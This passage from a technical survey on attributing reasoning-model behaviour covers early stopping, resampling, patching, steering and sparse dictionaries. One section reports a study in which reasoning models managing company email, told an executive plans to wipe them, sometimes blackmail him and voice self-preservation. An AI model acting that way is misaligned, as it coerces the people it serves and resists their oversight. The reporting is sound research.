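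The text before the second token looks like ordinary reasoning. On AIME 2024, when this model wrote a second token under DEER, the median response had 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait" before it, and 463 tokens and no uses after it. Across benchmarks, the length of the continuation correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens DEER removed. The continuation can cancel most of the saving. In QwQ-32B, DEER shortened the reasoning section by 44 percent but the whole response by only 9 percent, although a more generous limit on the answer section may exaggerate the difference.

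Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens pay too little attention to the inserted one. They added a constant α to its attention score, before the scores become weights, in every layer and head and at every later position. If the token had weight $a$, its new weight is

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\alpha}}{1-a+a\,e^{\alpha}}.$$

At α = 4, the setting used for the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, the edit raises an attention weight of 0.001 to 0.05 and one of 0.1 to 0.86. It therefore has a large effect on heads that already attend to the token and little effect on the rest.

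Raising attention to other tokens in the same model tested whether the effect is specific to the inserted token. Raising attention to the start-of-thinking token, or to the token ten positions before the inserted one, gave no clear reduction in second tokens, and raising it to the token immediately before the inserted one made them more common. The same pattern held in Qwen3-14B. These are good controls for position, and they rule out the possibility that any change to attention would produce the reduction.

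Attention is not the only way to get the effect, however. The next comparison uses the distilled 14-billion-parameter model with DEER.

| Intervention after the early stop | Second token | Length of answer section | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 1,252 tokens | 73.3% |
| Raise attention to the token (α = 4) | 3.8% | 667 tokens | 75.1% |
| Insert the token twice | 4.4% | 761 tokens | 73.3% |
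| Announce the final answer in a sentence before the token | 0.1% | 444 tokens | 74.6% |
| Lower attention to the token (α = −4) | 13.3% | 1,658 tokens | 71.2% |
| Forbid a second token | 0.0% | 2,189 tokens | 69.4% |

A plain sentence worked better than the attention edit on both measures of stopping, so insufficient attention is at most part of the cause. Raising attention helped much less in QwQ-32B. The model wrote a second token in 60 percent of responses even when the researchers gave it an empty thinking section, which suggests that it learned this behaviour in training.

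The continued reasoning often helps. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where the distilled 14-billion-parameter model had written a second token, raising attention lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 79.8 percent. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B continued reasoning after 77 percent of wrong trial answers and, calculating from the published counts, about 35 percent of right ones. Unfinished reasoning evidently makes continuation more likely, but a correct answer doesn't prevent it.

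### What a stopping feature has to change

A feature said to govern stopping could affect whether the activations already determine the answer, how likely the end-of-thinking token is, or whether the model stops reasoning. Any of these can change without the others. R1's answer could often be read from the activations at the first step of a trace that continued for many more steps. Forbidding a second end-of-thinking token set its probability to zero and made the distilled model's answer section 75 percent longer. Lowering attention to the first end-of-thinking token made a second one less frequent but also lengthened the answers.

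An experiment that measures only one of these outcomes can't support a claim about the others. Probes for correctness, like the answer probes here, measure what information is available. Cheng and colleagues' test of whether a trace ends within 128 tokens measures the token, as do most reports of shorter reasoning sections. To find out whether the reasoning has stopped, researchers also need to examine the answer section, including its length and any further hesitation words.

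When Sheng and colleagues steered models toward shorter reasoning, the answer section stayed about as long as before, even in QwQ-32B, the model that most often kept reasoning after DEER inserted the token. Perhaps a model's state is closer to that of a natural ending when steering leads it to write the token itself than when the token is inserted. Researchers could test this by stopping the same traces at the same positions, once by steering and once by insertion, and comparing the text that follows.

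## Attribution across a whole trace

Most of the attributions so far explain a single next token, such as "Wait" or the end-of-thinking token. But backtracking takes many tokens, and the model samples each one partly at random and then takes it as input. An internal change can therefore affect later behaviour through the text it leads the model to write, as well as through the activations.

### Fixed text and regenerated text

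To measure the direct effect of an intervention, a researcher holds the text fixed, runs the normal and the altered network over it, and compares their next-token probabilities. To measure the total effect, the researcher lets each network write its own continuation many times and counts how often the behaviour occurs. (In attribution patching, "direct" and "indirect" described routes through the layers of a single forward pass. Here the indirect route runs through the text.)

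The two effects can differ widely. Suppose a model has just proposed an answer, and removing a feature cuts the chance that the next word is "Wait" from 0.6 to 0.1, but cuts the chance of backtracking within three sentences only from 0.7 to 0.6. By the necessity formula given earlier, the feature scores 0.83 for the word and 0.14 for backtracking. It therefore affects whether the model says "Wait" next much more than whether it backtracks.

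Suppose that, before the removal, 90 percent of continuations opening with "Wait" led to a backtrack, as did 40 percent of the others. The overall chance of backtracking was then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. If those rates had stayed the same after the removal, the chance would have fallen to 0.45. Since it fell only to 0.6, the other openings must now lead to a backtrack 57 percent of the time. The model has partly compensated for the removal by backtracking more often after other openings.

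Measuring a feature's effect on fixed text can also understate its importance. The feature may only slightly change the probability of one early planning sentence, yet everything that follows may depend on that sentence. Hu and colleagues measured their adapter features both on fixed traces and in regenerated responses. On fixed traces, removing the reasoning features changed predictions about as much as removing the general-language features, but in regenerated responses it saved twice as many tokens.

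Total effects are also harder to measure. One forward pass gives the exact probability of "Wait", but estimating the chance of backtracking requires sampling continuations. Reliably detecting a fall in that chance from 0.7 to 0.6 takes about 350 continuations with the feature and 350 without it.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

Researchers have studied total effects mainly for sentences rather than features. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and ten hard mathematics problems that it solves between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. For each sentence in a trace, they had the model continue to a final answer 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it.

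Let $A$ be the final answer when the trace keeps sentence $S_i$, and $A'$ the answer when the model writes another sentence, $T_i$, in its place. The sentence's counterfactual importance is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr].$$

The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements that a separate model judges to have a different meaning. Without this condition, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would seem unimportant, because most replacements would repeat it. If the model answers correctly 80 percent of the time with the sentence and 50 percent without it, and all its wrong answers are the same, the sentence's importance is 0.22.

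Earlier work often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the trace and forcing an answer, which ranked calculations highest. Resampling gave the highest scores to planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracks. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first works towards 20, by counting four bits for each of the five digits, and its expected accuracy falls. In sentence 13 it sets out to convert the number to decimal, and expected accuracy rises sharply because this conversion leads to the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer at that point did not show the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

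Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects between sentences. They blocked all attention to one sentence, kept the text fixed, and recorded how much the predictions changed in each later sentence. The average rank correlation with the resampling scores was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Even so, ranking sentences by direct effects is a poor substitute for ranking them by total effects. The researchers also acknowledge that blocking attention puts the network in an unusual state.

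### Ideas that return after removal

A model can write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling repeatedly. If a similar sentence reappears, they resample from that point, and they continue until the idea stays away. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. A revised importance score then uses only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence appears anywhere:

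$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr].$$

They applied both scores to a test in which a model manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair, and it sometimes responds with blackmail. In four reasoning models, self-preservation statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their revised importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, although a reader would naturally take them to reveal the motive. Planning sentences scored higher. The original score was roughly equal for every type of sentence, so it could not show this difference.

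Planning scores high partly because of how the revised measure is built, since a continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail is very unlikely to end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is harder to attribute to the measure. But it covers only the effect of sentences, and Macar and colleagues caution that it is not definitive evidence about self-preservation inside the network. An internal feature for self-preservation could influence the decision without depending on any sentence that mentions survival.

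They also tested whether researchers can learn a sentence's effect by writing one themselves. They inserted expressions of doubt, ethical concern and the like into the blackmail traces. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other traces, changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with the same meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. The contrast was weaker in mathematics, where the model's own sentences had a slightly larger average effect than handwritten ones, but the model continued as if nothing had happened after 32 percent of its own and only 9 percent of the handwritten ones. Unnatural wording alone therefore can't explain why some of the confident sentences that Cheng and colleagues inserted had small effects.

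A further experiment separates the effect of a hint from the effect of the text written under its influence. The researchers gave the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice questions containing a hint toward a wrong option. For each of 40 questions, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentences of this trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. As they copied more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had evidently influenced many small choices in the trace, including whether to backtrack, since "Wait" was 30 percent less common in hinted traces. An attribution graph for any one token would capture little of an influence like this.

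The main drawback of resampling is the amount of computation it takes. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so resampling every sentence 100 times would take roughly 30 million tokens per trace. *Forking Fast* (2026) pools samples from neighbouring positions where the distribution of outcomes changes little, which reduces the number of samples about fourfold without losing accuracy in finding turning points.

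### Removing sentences from a fixed trace

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoids resampling altogether. It divides the question and the response into units, such as sentences, and estimates how much each unit raises the probability of every later one. It models the average log-probability per token of output unit $y_t$ as

$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier units}) \approx \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau) + \gamma_t,$$

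where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it has been deleted. The $x_s$ are units of the question, and the coefficients α and β are the attributions.

The standard version deletes one unit at a time and runs the model once over the remaining text. If a sentence's average log-probability is −0.3 normally and −0.8 without an earlier sentence, the earlier sentence gets a coefficient of 0.5. Fitting the linear model to single deletions alone, without the optional sparsity penalty, returns exactly these differences. The linear model adds information only when the method also deletes units in pairs.

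To test the attributions, the researchers delete up to 20 percent of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measure how far the log-probability of the later unit falls. They plot this drop against the share of units deleted, and a larger area under the curve counts as greater faithfulness. The table shows how much larger the area was for AttriCoT than for the better of two versions of the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors*. The column headed "Qwen3 8B, distilled" gives results for a Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek's traces.

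| Dataset | Distilled Llama 8B | Distilled Qwen 14B | Qwen3 8B, distilled | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +18% | +19% | +12% | +3% |
| MATH500 | +13% | +16% | +17% | +10% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +14% | +16% | +11% | +9% |
| GPQA Diamond | +12% | +15% | +20% | +21% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | +1% | +4% | 0% | 0% |

Asking a language model to rank the units did much worse than either method. The test favours AttriCoT over masking, however, because it measures the quantity that AttriCoT estimates, whereas the masking method measures changes in the whole next-token distribution. The scores are also "faithful" only in the sense that they predict how the model's output probabilities respond to deletions. The method does not try to describe the internal causes.

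The researchers name the linear equation and deleting one sentence at a time as limitations. Both matter for reasoning models, which often state the same result several times. If two sentences contain the answer, deleting either one may change little, so both get low scores. The enhanced version doubles the number of runs by also deleting random pairs of sentences, and it improved the results by about 1 percent or less. In a trace of 144 sentences, 144 random pairs would cover only about 1.4 percent of possible pairs, so the method would rarely delete both copies of a result together.

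The scores showed that dependence on the question was high at the start of the response, fell, and then rose again between halfway and four fifths of the way through. The second rise came later for harder problems. This pattern may be relevant to backtracking. The researchers suggest that the models have reached an answer by then and are checking it against the question, but they have not yet tested this.

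### Following attention heads over token positions

Sequential activation patching works with parts of the network instead of sentences. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), Dura, Öztürk and Tekir applied it to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model without reasoning training, on 32 simple word problems. They ran each problem with two prompts, one that leads the model to write out its working and one that leads it to answer directly. For each token of the working, they copied the output of one attention head into the direct run, just after the words "The answer is". They grouped the results by part of speech to reduce noise.

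No single head changed the answer much, so the researchers patched the three best heads for each part of speech at once. This moved the direct run's predictions substantially toward those of the run with working. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce it.

They then set the selected heads to zero. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model solved when the heads were chosen by how close patching them brought the next-token probabilities to those of the run with working.

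| Heads set to zero | Bare equation | Direct answer | Written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Chosen by patching from the same problem | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Chosen by patching from another problem | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chosen by patching in random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Without the selected heads, the model solved none of the 32 problems, down from 21. It solved 12 without randomly chosen heads, but only 4 without heads chosen for their response to random activations, and with so few problems the difference between 0 and 4 could be chance. Dura and colleagues accept that this last control may pick out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance, and the main selection may do so too. The selected heads also matter for bare equations, so they are not specific to written reasoning. The researchers describe them as supporting several overlapping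 functions.

The patching takes activations from all of the working but measures only the first token of the answer, so it still attributes a single prediction. The ablation in the last column measures a total effect, because the heads stay at zero while the model writes. The patching would be hard to scale up, because each token position took about 30 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, a trace of 4,200 tokens would take about 35 hours, even for this very small model.

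### Joining sentences and features

Sentence-level methods can find where a trace changed course, and feature-level methods can suggest which features led the model to write the sentence there. To combine them, a researcher could use resampling to find an important backtrack, list the features that promote its first word, and ablate each one while the model writes a new continuation. Giving that continuation to the unaltered model, much as Macar and colleagues transplanted hinted text, would show how much of the ablation's effect passes through the words.

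Several studies do part of this. Zhao and colleagues and Shen and colleagues built graphs of internal features for separate steps or sentences, but they did not regenerate the text to measure how each feature affects the rest of the trace. *GraphGhost* (2025) links such graphs by tracing a token back to the earlier tokens that contributed to it, then doing the same for each of those that the model generated. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up contributions over all direct and indirect paths in models that read images, because tracing that stops earlier credits the intermediate reasoning and misses the part of the image it came from. Both follow only the text that the model wrote, so neither can show what it would have written otherwise.

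In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) connected resampling to activations more directly. They sampled ten continuations after every sentence to estimate the probability of a later behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, and trained linear probes to predict this probability from the activations at the end of the sentence. In 64 to 91 percent of cases, the probes correctly predicted whether the probability was above 50 percent. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already occurred, were much worse at predicting it early in the trace. If the same is true of backtracking, a direction fitted to backtracking sentences may miss whatever leads up to them. This supports Ward and colleagues' decision to fit their direction to earlier text.

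Kortukov and colleagues also used probes to control behaviour, replacing the linear probes with small neural networks that predicted slightly better. At each step they generated several candidate sentences and kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability. In the distilled Llama model, this raised the compliance rate from 70 percent to 90 percent or lowered it to 29 percent. Because the intervention selects text and does not edit the activations, it shows that the probes' predictions are useful, but not that the model uses the information the probes detect.

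None of these studies ablates individual features before an important backtrack and regenerates what follows. The experiment would be feasible for a single "Wait". It would take about 3 million tokens, a tenth of the number needed to resample one whole trace, assuming 100 active features, 350 continuations for each feature and three sentences per continuation.

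## How interventions and feature dictionaries can mislead

An intervention can change a model's output through a route that the model never normally uses. It can also leave the output unchanged even though the altered part matters. Learned features add uncertainty because a second dictionary trained on the same activations may divide them differently.

### Patching along a single direction

When Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between questions, they copied the whole vector at one position, so the new vector was one that the model had really produced. A narrower patch copies only the component along one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

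$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^{\mathsf T}h_A - v^{\mathsf T}h_B)\,v.$$

Suppose the activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 when the model is about to backtrack and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second would raise the score of "Wait", but it is always 0 in ordinary text. A researcher patches the activation from a run where it is (1, 0) into a run where it is (0, 0).

| Patched | New vector | Second number, which the output reads |
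|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the output. The diagonal differs between the runs because of the first number and affects the output because of the second, but the two numbers are not connected in the model. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the diagonal stores the decision to backtrack. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

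Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John hand over a bottle of milk, the model predicts Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass along the order of the two names, and had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that layer's neurons for the direction whose patching did most to make the model predict the wrong name. The layer turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space cannot affect later computation. To test for the illusion, they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions and patched along the rest.

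| Patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect, while the one in the residual stream kept nearly all of it. A simpler warning sign is that patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer did not have the intended effect. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the explanation is two signals in the layer that normally cancel, because almost every MLP layer between two parts that communicate would have to contain such signals.

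Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that changing only 4.2 percent of predictions means finding nothing, since their own searches often reach about 85 percent on other tasks. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the prediction on its own.

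Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. Their example is a small network whose hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$ and whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the input to the output, so its direction should pass. When they removed the disconnected part of this direction and patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was only 1.8. However, they did not rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires, and with rescaling the output is 5. The illusory direction, along the sum of the first two numbers, also gives 5 after rescaling. The example therefore still counts against the test, but because the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, not because it rejects the good one.

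They prefer to describe the phenomenon as an ordinary fact about distributed representations. That is reasonable for studying which directions can control the output. But attribution requires finding the directions the model uses, so a direction that affects the output only by changing a normally constant value is misleading.

The danger is greatest for directions found by optimising their effect. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to make a base model imitate a reasoning model, so some of those vectors may work through routes that are unused in the base model. A difference in means is safer in this respect, because a number that never varies has the same average in both groups and so contributes nothing to the difference. In the two-number example the difference is (1, 0), and patching along it correctly has no effect. The backtracking direction of Ward and colleagues and the confidence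 direction of Cheng and colleagues are both differences in means.

### Interventions that find too little

Ablation can also miss a real cause when another component compensates for its removal. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of "Wait", and a later attention head, normally inactive, adds 1.5 when the feature is missing. Ablating the feature lowers the logit by only 0.5, a quarter of the feature's ordinary contribution. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others that found such backup behaviour in large language models. This backup differs from the overlap between Gemma's token positions, which hold similar information even without an intervention.

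A researcher can measure compensation by ablating the feature twice, once normally and once with later components held at their values from the unaltered run. In the example, the logit falls by 0.5 the first time and by 2 the second, so the compensation is 1.5. Holding later components fixed also blocks the feature's ordinary effects through them, so the comparison is easiest to interpret for features close to the output, such as those that directly promote hesitation tokens. Backup behaviour might be another reason Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values to change the output.

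Steering can fail for equally unclear reasons. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout from the last few reasoning tokens predicted how strongly an agent favoured one action over the others, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a chosen action produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of the same length. This could mean that the model does not use the information at those positions, or that the steering used the wrong direction or the wrong layers. The experiment had no direction known to work in this model, so the null result does not show which explanation is right.

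### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* uses a counting argument to prove that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so its possible prompts produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space of activations. A steering vector moves an activation off one of these points, and the chance that it lands exactly on another is zero. The proof covers random vectors and differences in means. Even a vector chosen to reproduce another prompt's activation at one position almost surely fails to match that prompt's activation at the next.

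On its own, this is a weak objection to steering, because it applies equally to a steering vector with a billionth of the residual stream's norm. The proof concerns exact equality, and the researchers leave closeness to future work. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers.

Their experiments are more informative about distance. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. In three chat models of about 1 billion parameters or less, it recovered the original prompts exactly from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token. When they forced it to take the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and running that prompt produced ordinary behaviour. So no other prompt of the same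 length came closer to producing the steered state. The experiments used 10 prompts for each of two kinds of behaviour, and none of the models was a reasoning model.

The shape of the natural states matters, as does the distance from them. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle, and its midpoint is about 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared the two kinds of path on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curve fitted to the activations changed the answers smoothly and in order, while steering in a straight line produced output probabilities far from the model's normal ones.

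*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) gives the measure of naturalness used in this work, which it credits to Wurgaft and colleagues:

$$E(\gamma)=\int_0^1 d\bigl(\gamma(t),\,\mathcal M_y\bigr)\,dt.$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is the model's output distribution at point $t$ along the path, $\mathcal M_y$ is a curve through its typical outputs, and $d$ is a distance between distributions. A low total means the outputs stayed plausible throughout.

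Stated confidence is also an ordered scale, and if it follows a curve in activation space, adding larger and larger multiples of one direction will move the activations off that curve. This might explain why the range of useful strengths was narrow in Qwen 3 32B, where a small push toward confidence shortened the traces and a push three times as large lengthened them. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering in a similar way, with small shifts changing behaviour selectively and larger ones increasingly damaging the model's general ability. But it assumes this steady loss of ability, so it cannot show that Qwen's traces lengthened for this reason. A more direct safeguard is to compare the results with natural variation, as Kumaran and colleagues did in Gemma. Studies that add vectors as large as the residual stream itself need this comparison most.

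### Verdicts that depend on the intervention

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how far a conclusion can depend on the kind of intervention. They studied attributions to input words instead of internal features. For each text they kept the 20 percent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and calculated how much of the model's prediction survived:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty input})}.$$

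If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.78 on the full text, 0.72 on the kept tokens and 0.50 on an empty input, the retention is 0.79, because the kept tokens preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 gain over the empty input. The win rate is the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that the attribution method beats, so 50 percent is no better than chance.

They removed the other tokens in two ways, by deleting them or by replacing them with text from other examples. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.2.

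| Task and attribution method | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Sentiment of long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

On the first task, attention looks slightly better than the gradient under deletion but worse than chance under replacement. Gaps this large are rare. Across 21 combinations of models and short-text tasks, the median difference for attention was 1.7 points, so switching between deletion and replacement would not have changed most conclusions.

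The random sets went through the same deletion or replacement as the chosen tokens, and the conclusion still reversed between the two methods. A matched random control therefore doesn't remove every artefact of the intervention. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. For internal features, the equivalent would be to ablate them to zero, ablate them to their average and patch in values from another run. Few of the attributions described so far have been tested in all three ways. Even changing the strength of a single intervention changed the outcome when Hu and colleagues subtracted their features from the distilled model.

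### Would another dictionary give the same answer?

The dictionaries in the earlier cases range from 5 features to 30 million, and size alone can change an attribution. In feature splitting, a small SAE's single feature for doubt may become several in a larger SAE, such as doubt about a calculation, the wording of the question or the choice of method. If ten features contribute equally to a behaviour, ablating one removes a tenth of the effect, and a researcher could conclude that no feature matters much.

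Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose general hesitation has one direction and the word "Wait" has another, both of length 1 and at right angles. An activation at "Wait" contains both. Two separate features would each need a strength of 1 to represent it, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the diagonal would need a strength of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training can therefore produce a "Wait" feature that includes the hesitation, plus a general hesitation feature that is active on "But" and "Hmm" but not on "Wait". Ablating the general feature would then have no effect at "Wait", where researchers studying backtracking would look for one. Absorption results from the same sparsity penalty that favours recurring cue words in Ma and colleagues' theorem.

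Galichin and colleagues' retraining experiment gives a rough idea of how stable features are. At most 60 percent of their 46 reasoning features had a close counterpart in the retrained SAE. Some of the others may have split into several features, but if a behaviour is attributed to one of the 46, the chance that another dictionary has a similar feature is only a little better than even.

A dictionary also leaves out part of what it describes. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Inserting SAEs at several layers, as circuit studies require, could make the predictions even worse.

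Some apparent findings may come from the method rather than the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions, because they made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper points out that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An SAE trained on a random network would probably still have features active on "Wait", since the word is in the input. Running a selection method such as ReasonScore on that SAE would show how many "reasoning features" the method finds in a network that does no reasoning.

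### The case for neurons

Researchers can avoid training a dictionary by using the model's own MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Using neurons avoids reconstruction error and the problem that two trained dictionaries can contain different features. Researchers moved away from neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs, and Anthropic (2023) judged them an unnatural unit for human understanding.

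Several groups challenged that judgement in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. In an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include. By contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in 2023.

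Part of the change comes from judging a neuron by its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure is more relevant for attribution on a single prompt, because a neuron that does different things in different contexts can still have a clear effect in each one.

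Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many neurons a model needs, using a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Short descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier.

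inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied by measuring 23 open models with the same allowance of 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
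| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This is the main argument for learned features. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder had about 235 active features per token, few enough for a person to read their labels, which would be impossible for 286,000 neurons. The comparison is uneven, because the neurons nearly preserve the model's predictions while the transcoder has an error of 21.7 percent. The neuron counts also include every neuron needed for accurate prediction, but a graph for one word can omit most of them, so Arora and colleagues' circuits can be small even if a token needs a great many neurons in total.

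Working with neurons doesn't make the unit of explanation obvious either. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so changing one neuron, like changing one split feature, may have a misleadingly small effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

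The neurons in a graph still have to be grouped, and the groups labelled. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. It calculates each neuron's share of the output by multiplying its activation by a gradient, using the same relevance propagation as Hu and colleagues, and keeps neurons whose share exceeds 0.5 percent. It then describes each neuron with two lists, one of how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and one of how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. A clustering algorithm groups neurons with similar lists, one language model writes a description of each group, and another predicts the lists from the description alone.

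On questions about state capitals, the researchers scored descriptions by the correlation between predicted and actual values. For input tokens, human-written descriptions averaged 0.78 and automatic ones 0.77. For outputs, human-written descriptions averaged 0.65 and automatic ones 0.81. The automatic descriptions had an advantage because the researchers generated several for each group and kept the one with the best score. Like other attribution graphs, the method also does not trace why one position attends to another.

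In their measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, the preceding eight tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In a long trace, a label based on a short passage around "Wait" could therefore miss the text that activated the neuron, which may be hundreds of tokens earlier.

Neurons have a practical advantage for comparing a reasoning model with its base, because fine-tuning keeps each neuron in the same place. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their bases neuron by neuron and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. They examined hidden or harmful behaviours rather than backtracking, but the same comparison would suit the two Llama models that Ward and colleagues studied, where a crosscoder can make a feature that both models share look new.

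### Benchmarks with known answers

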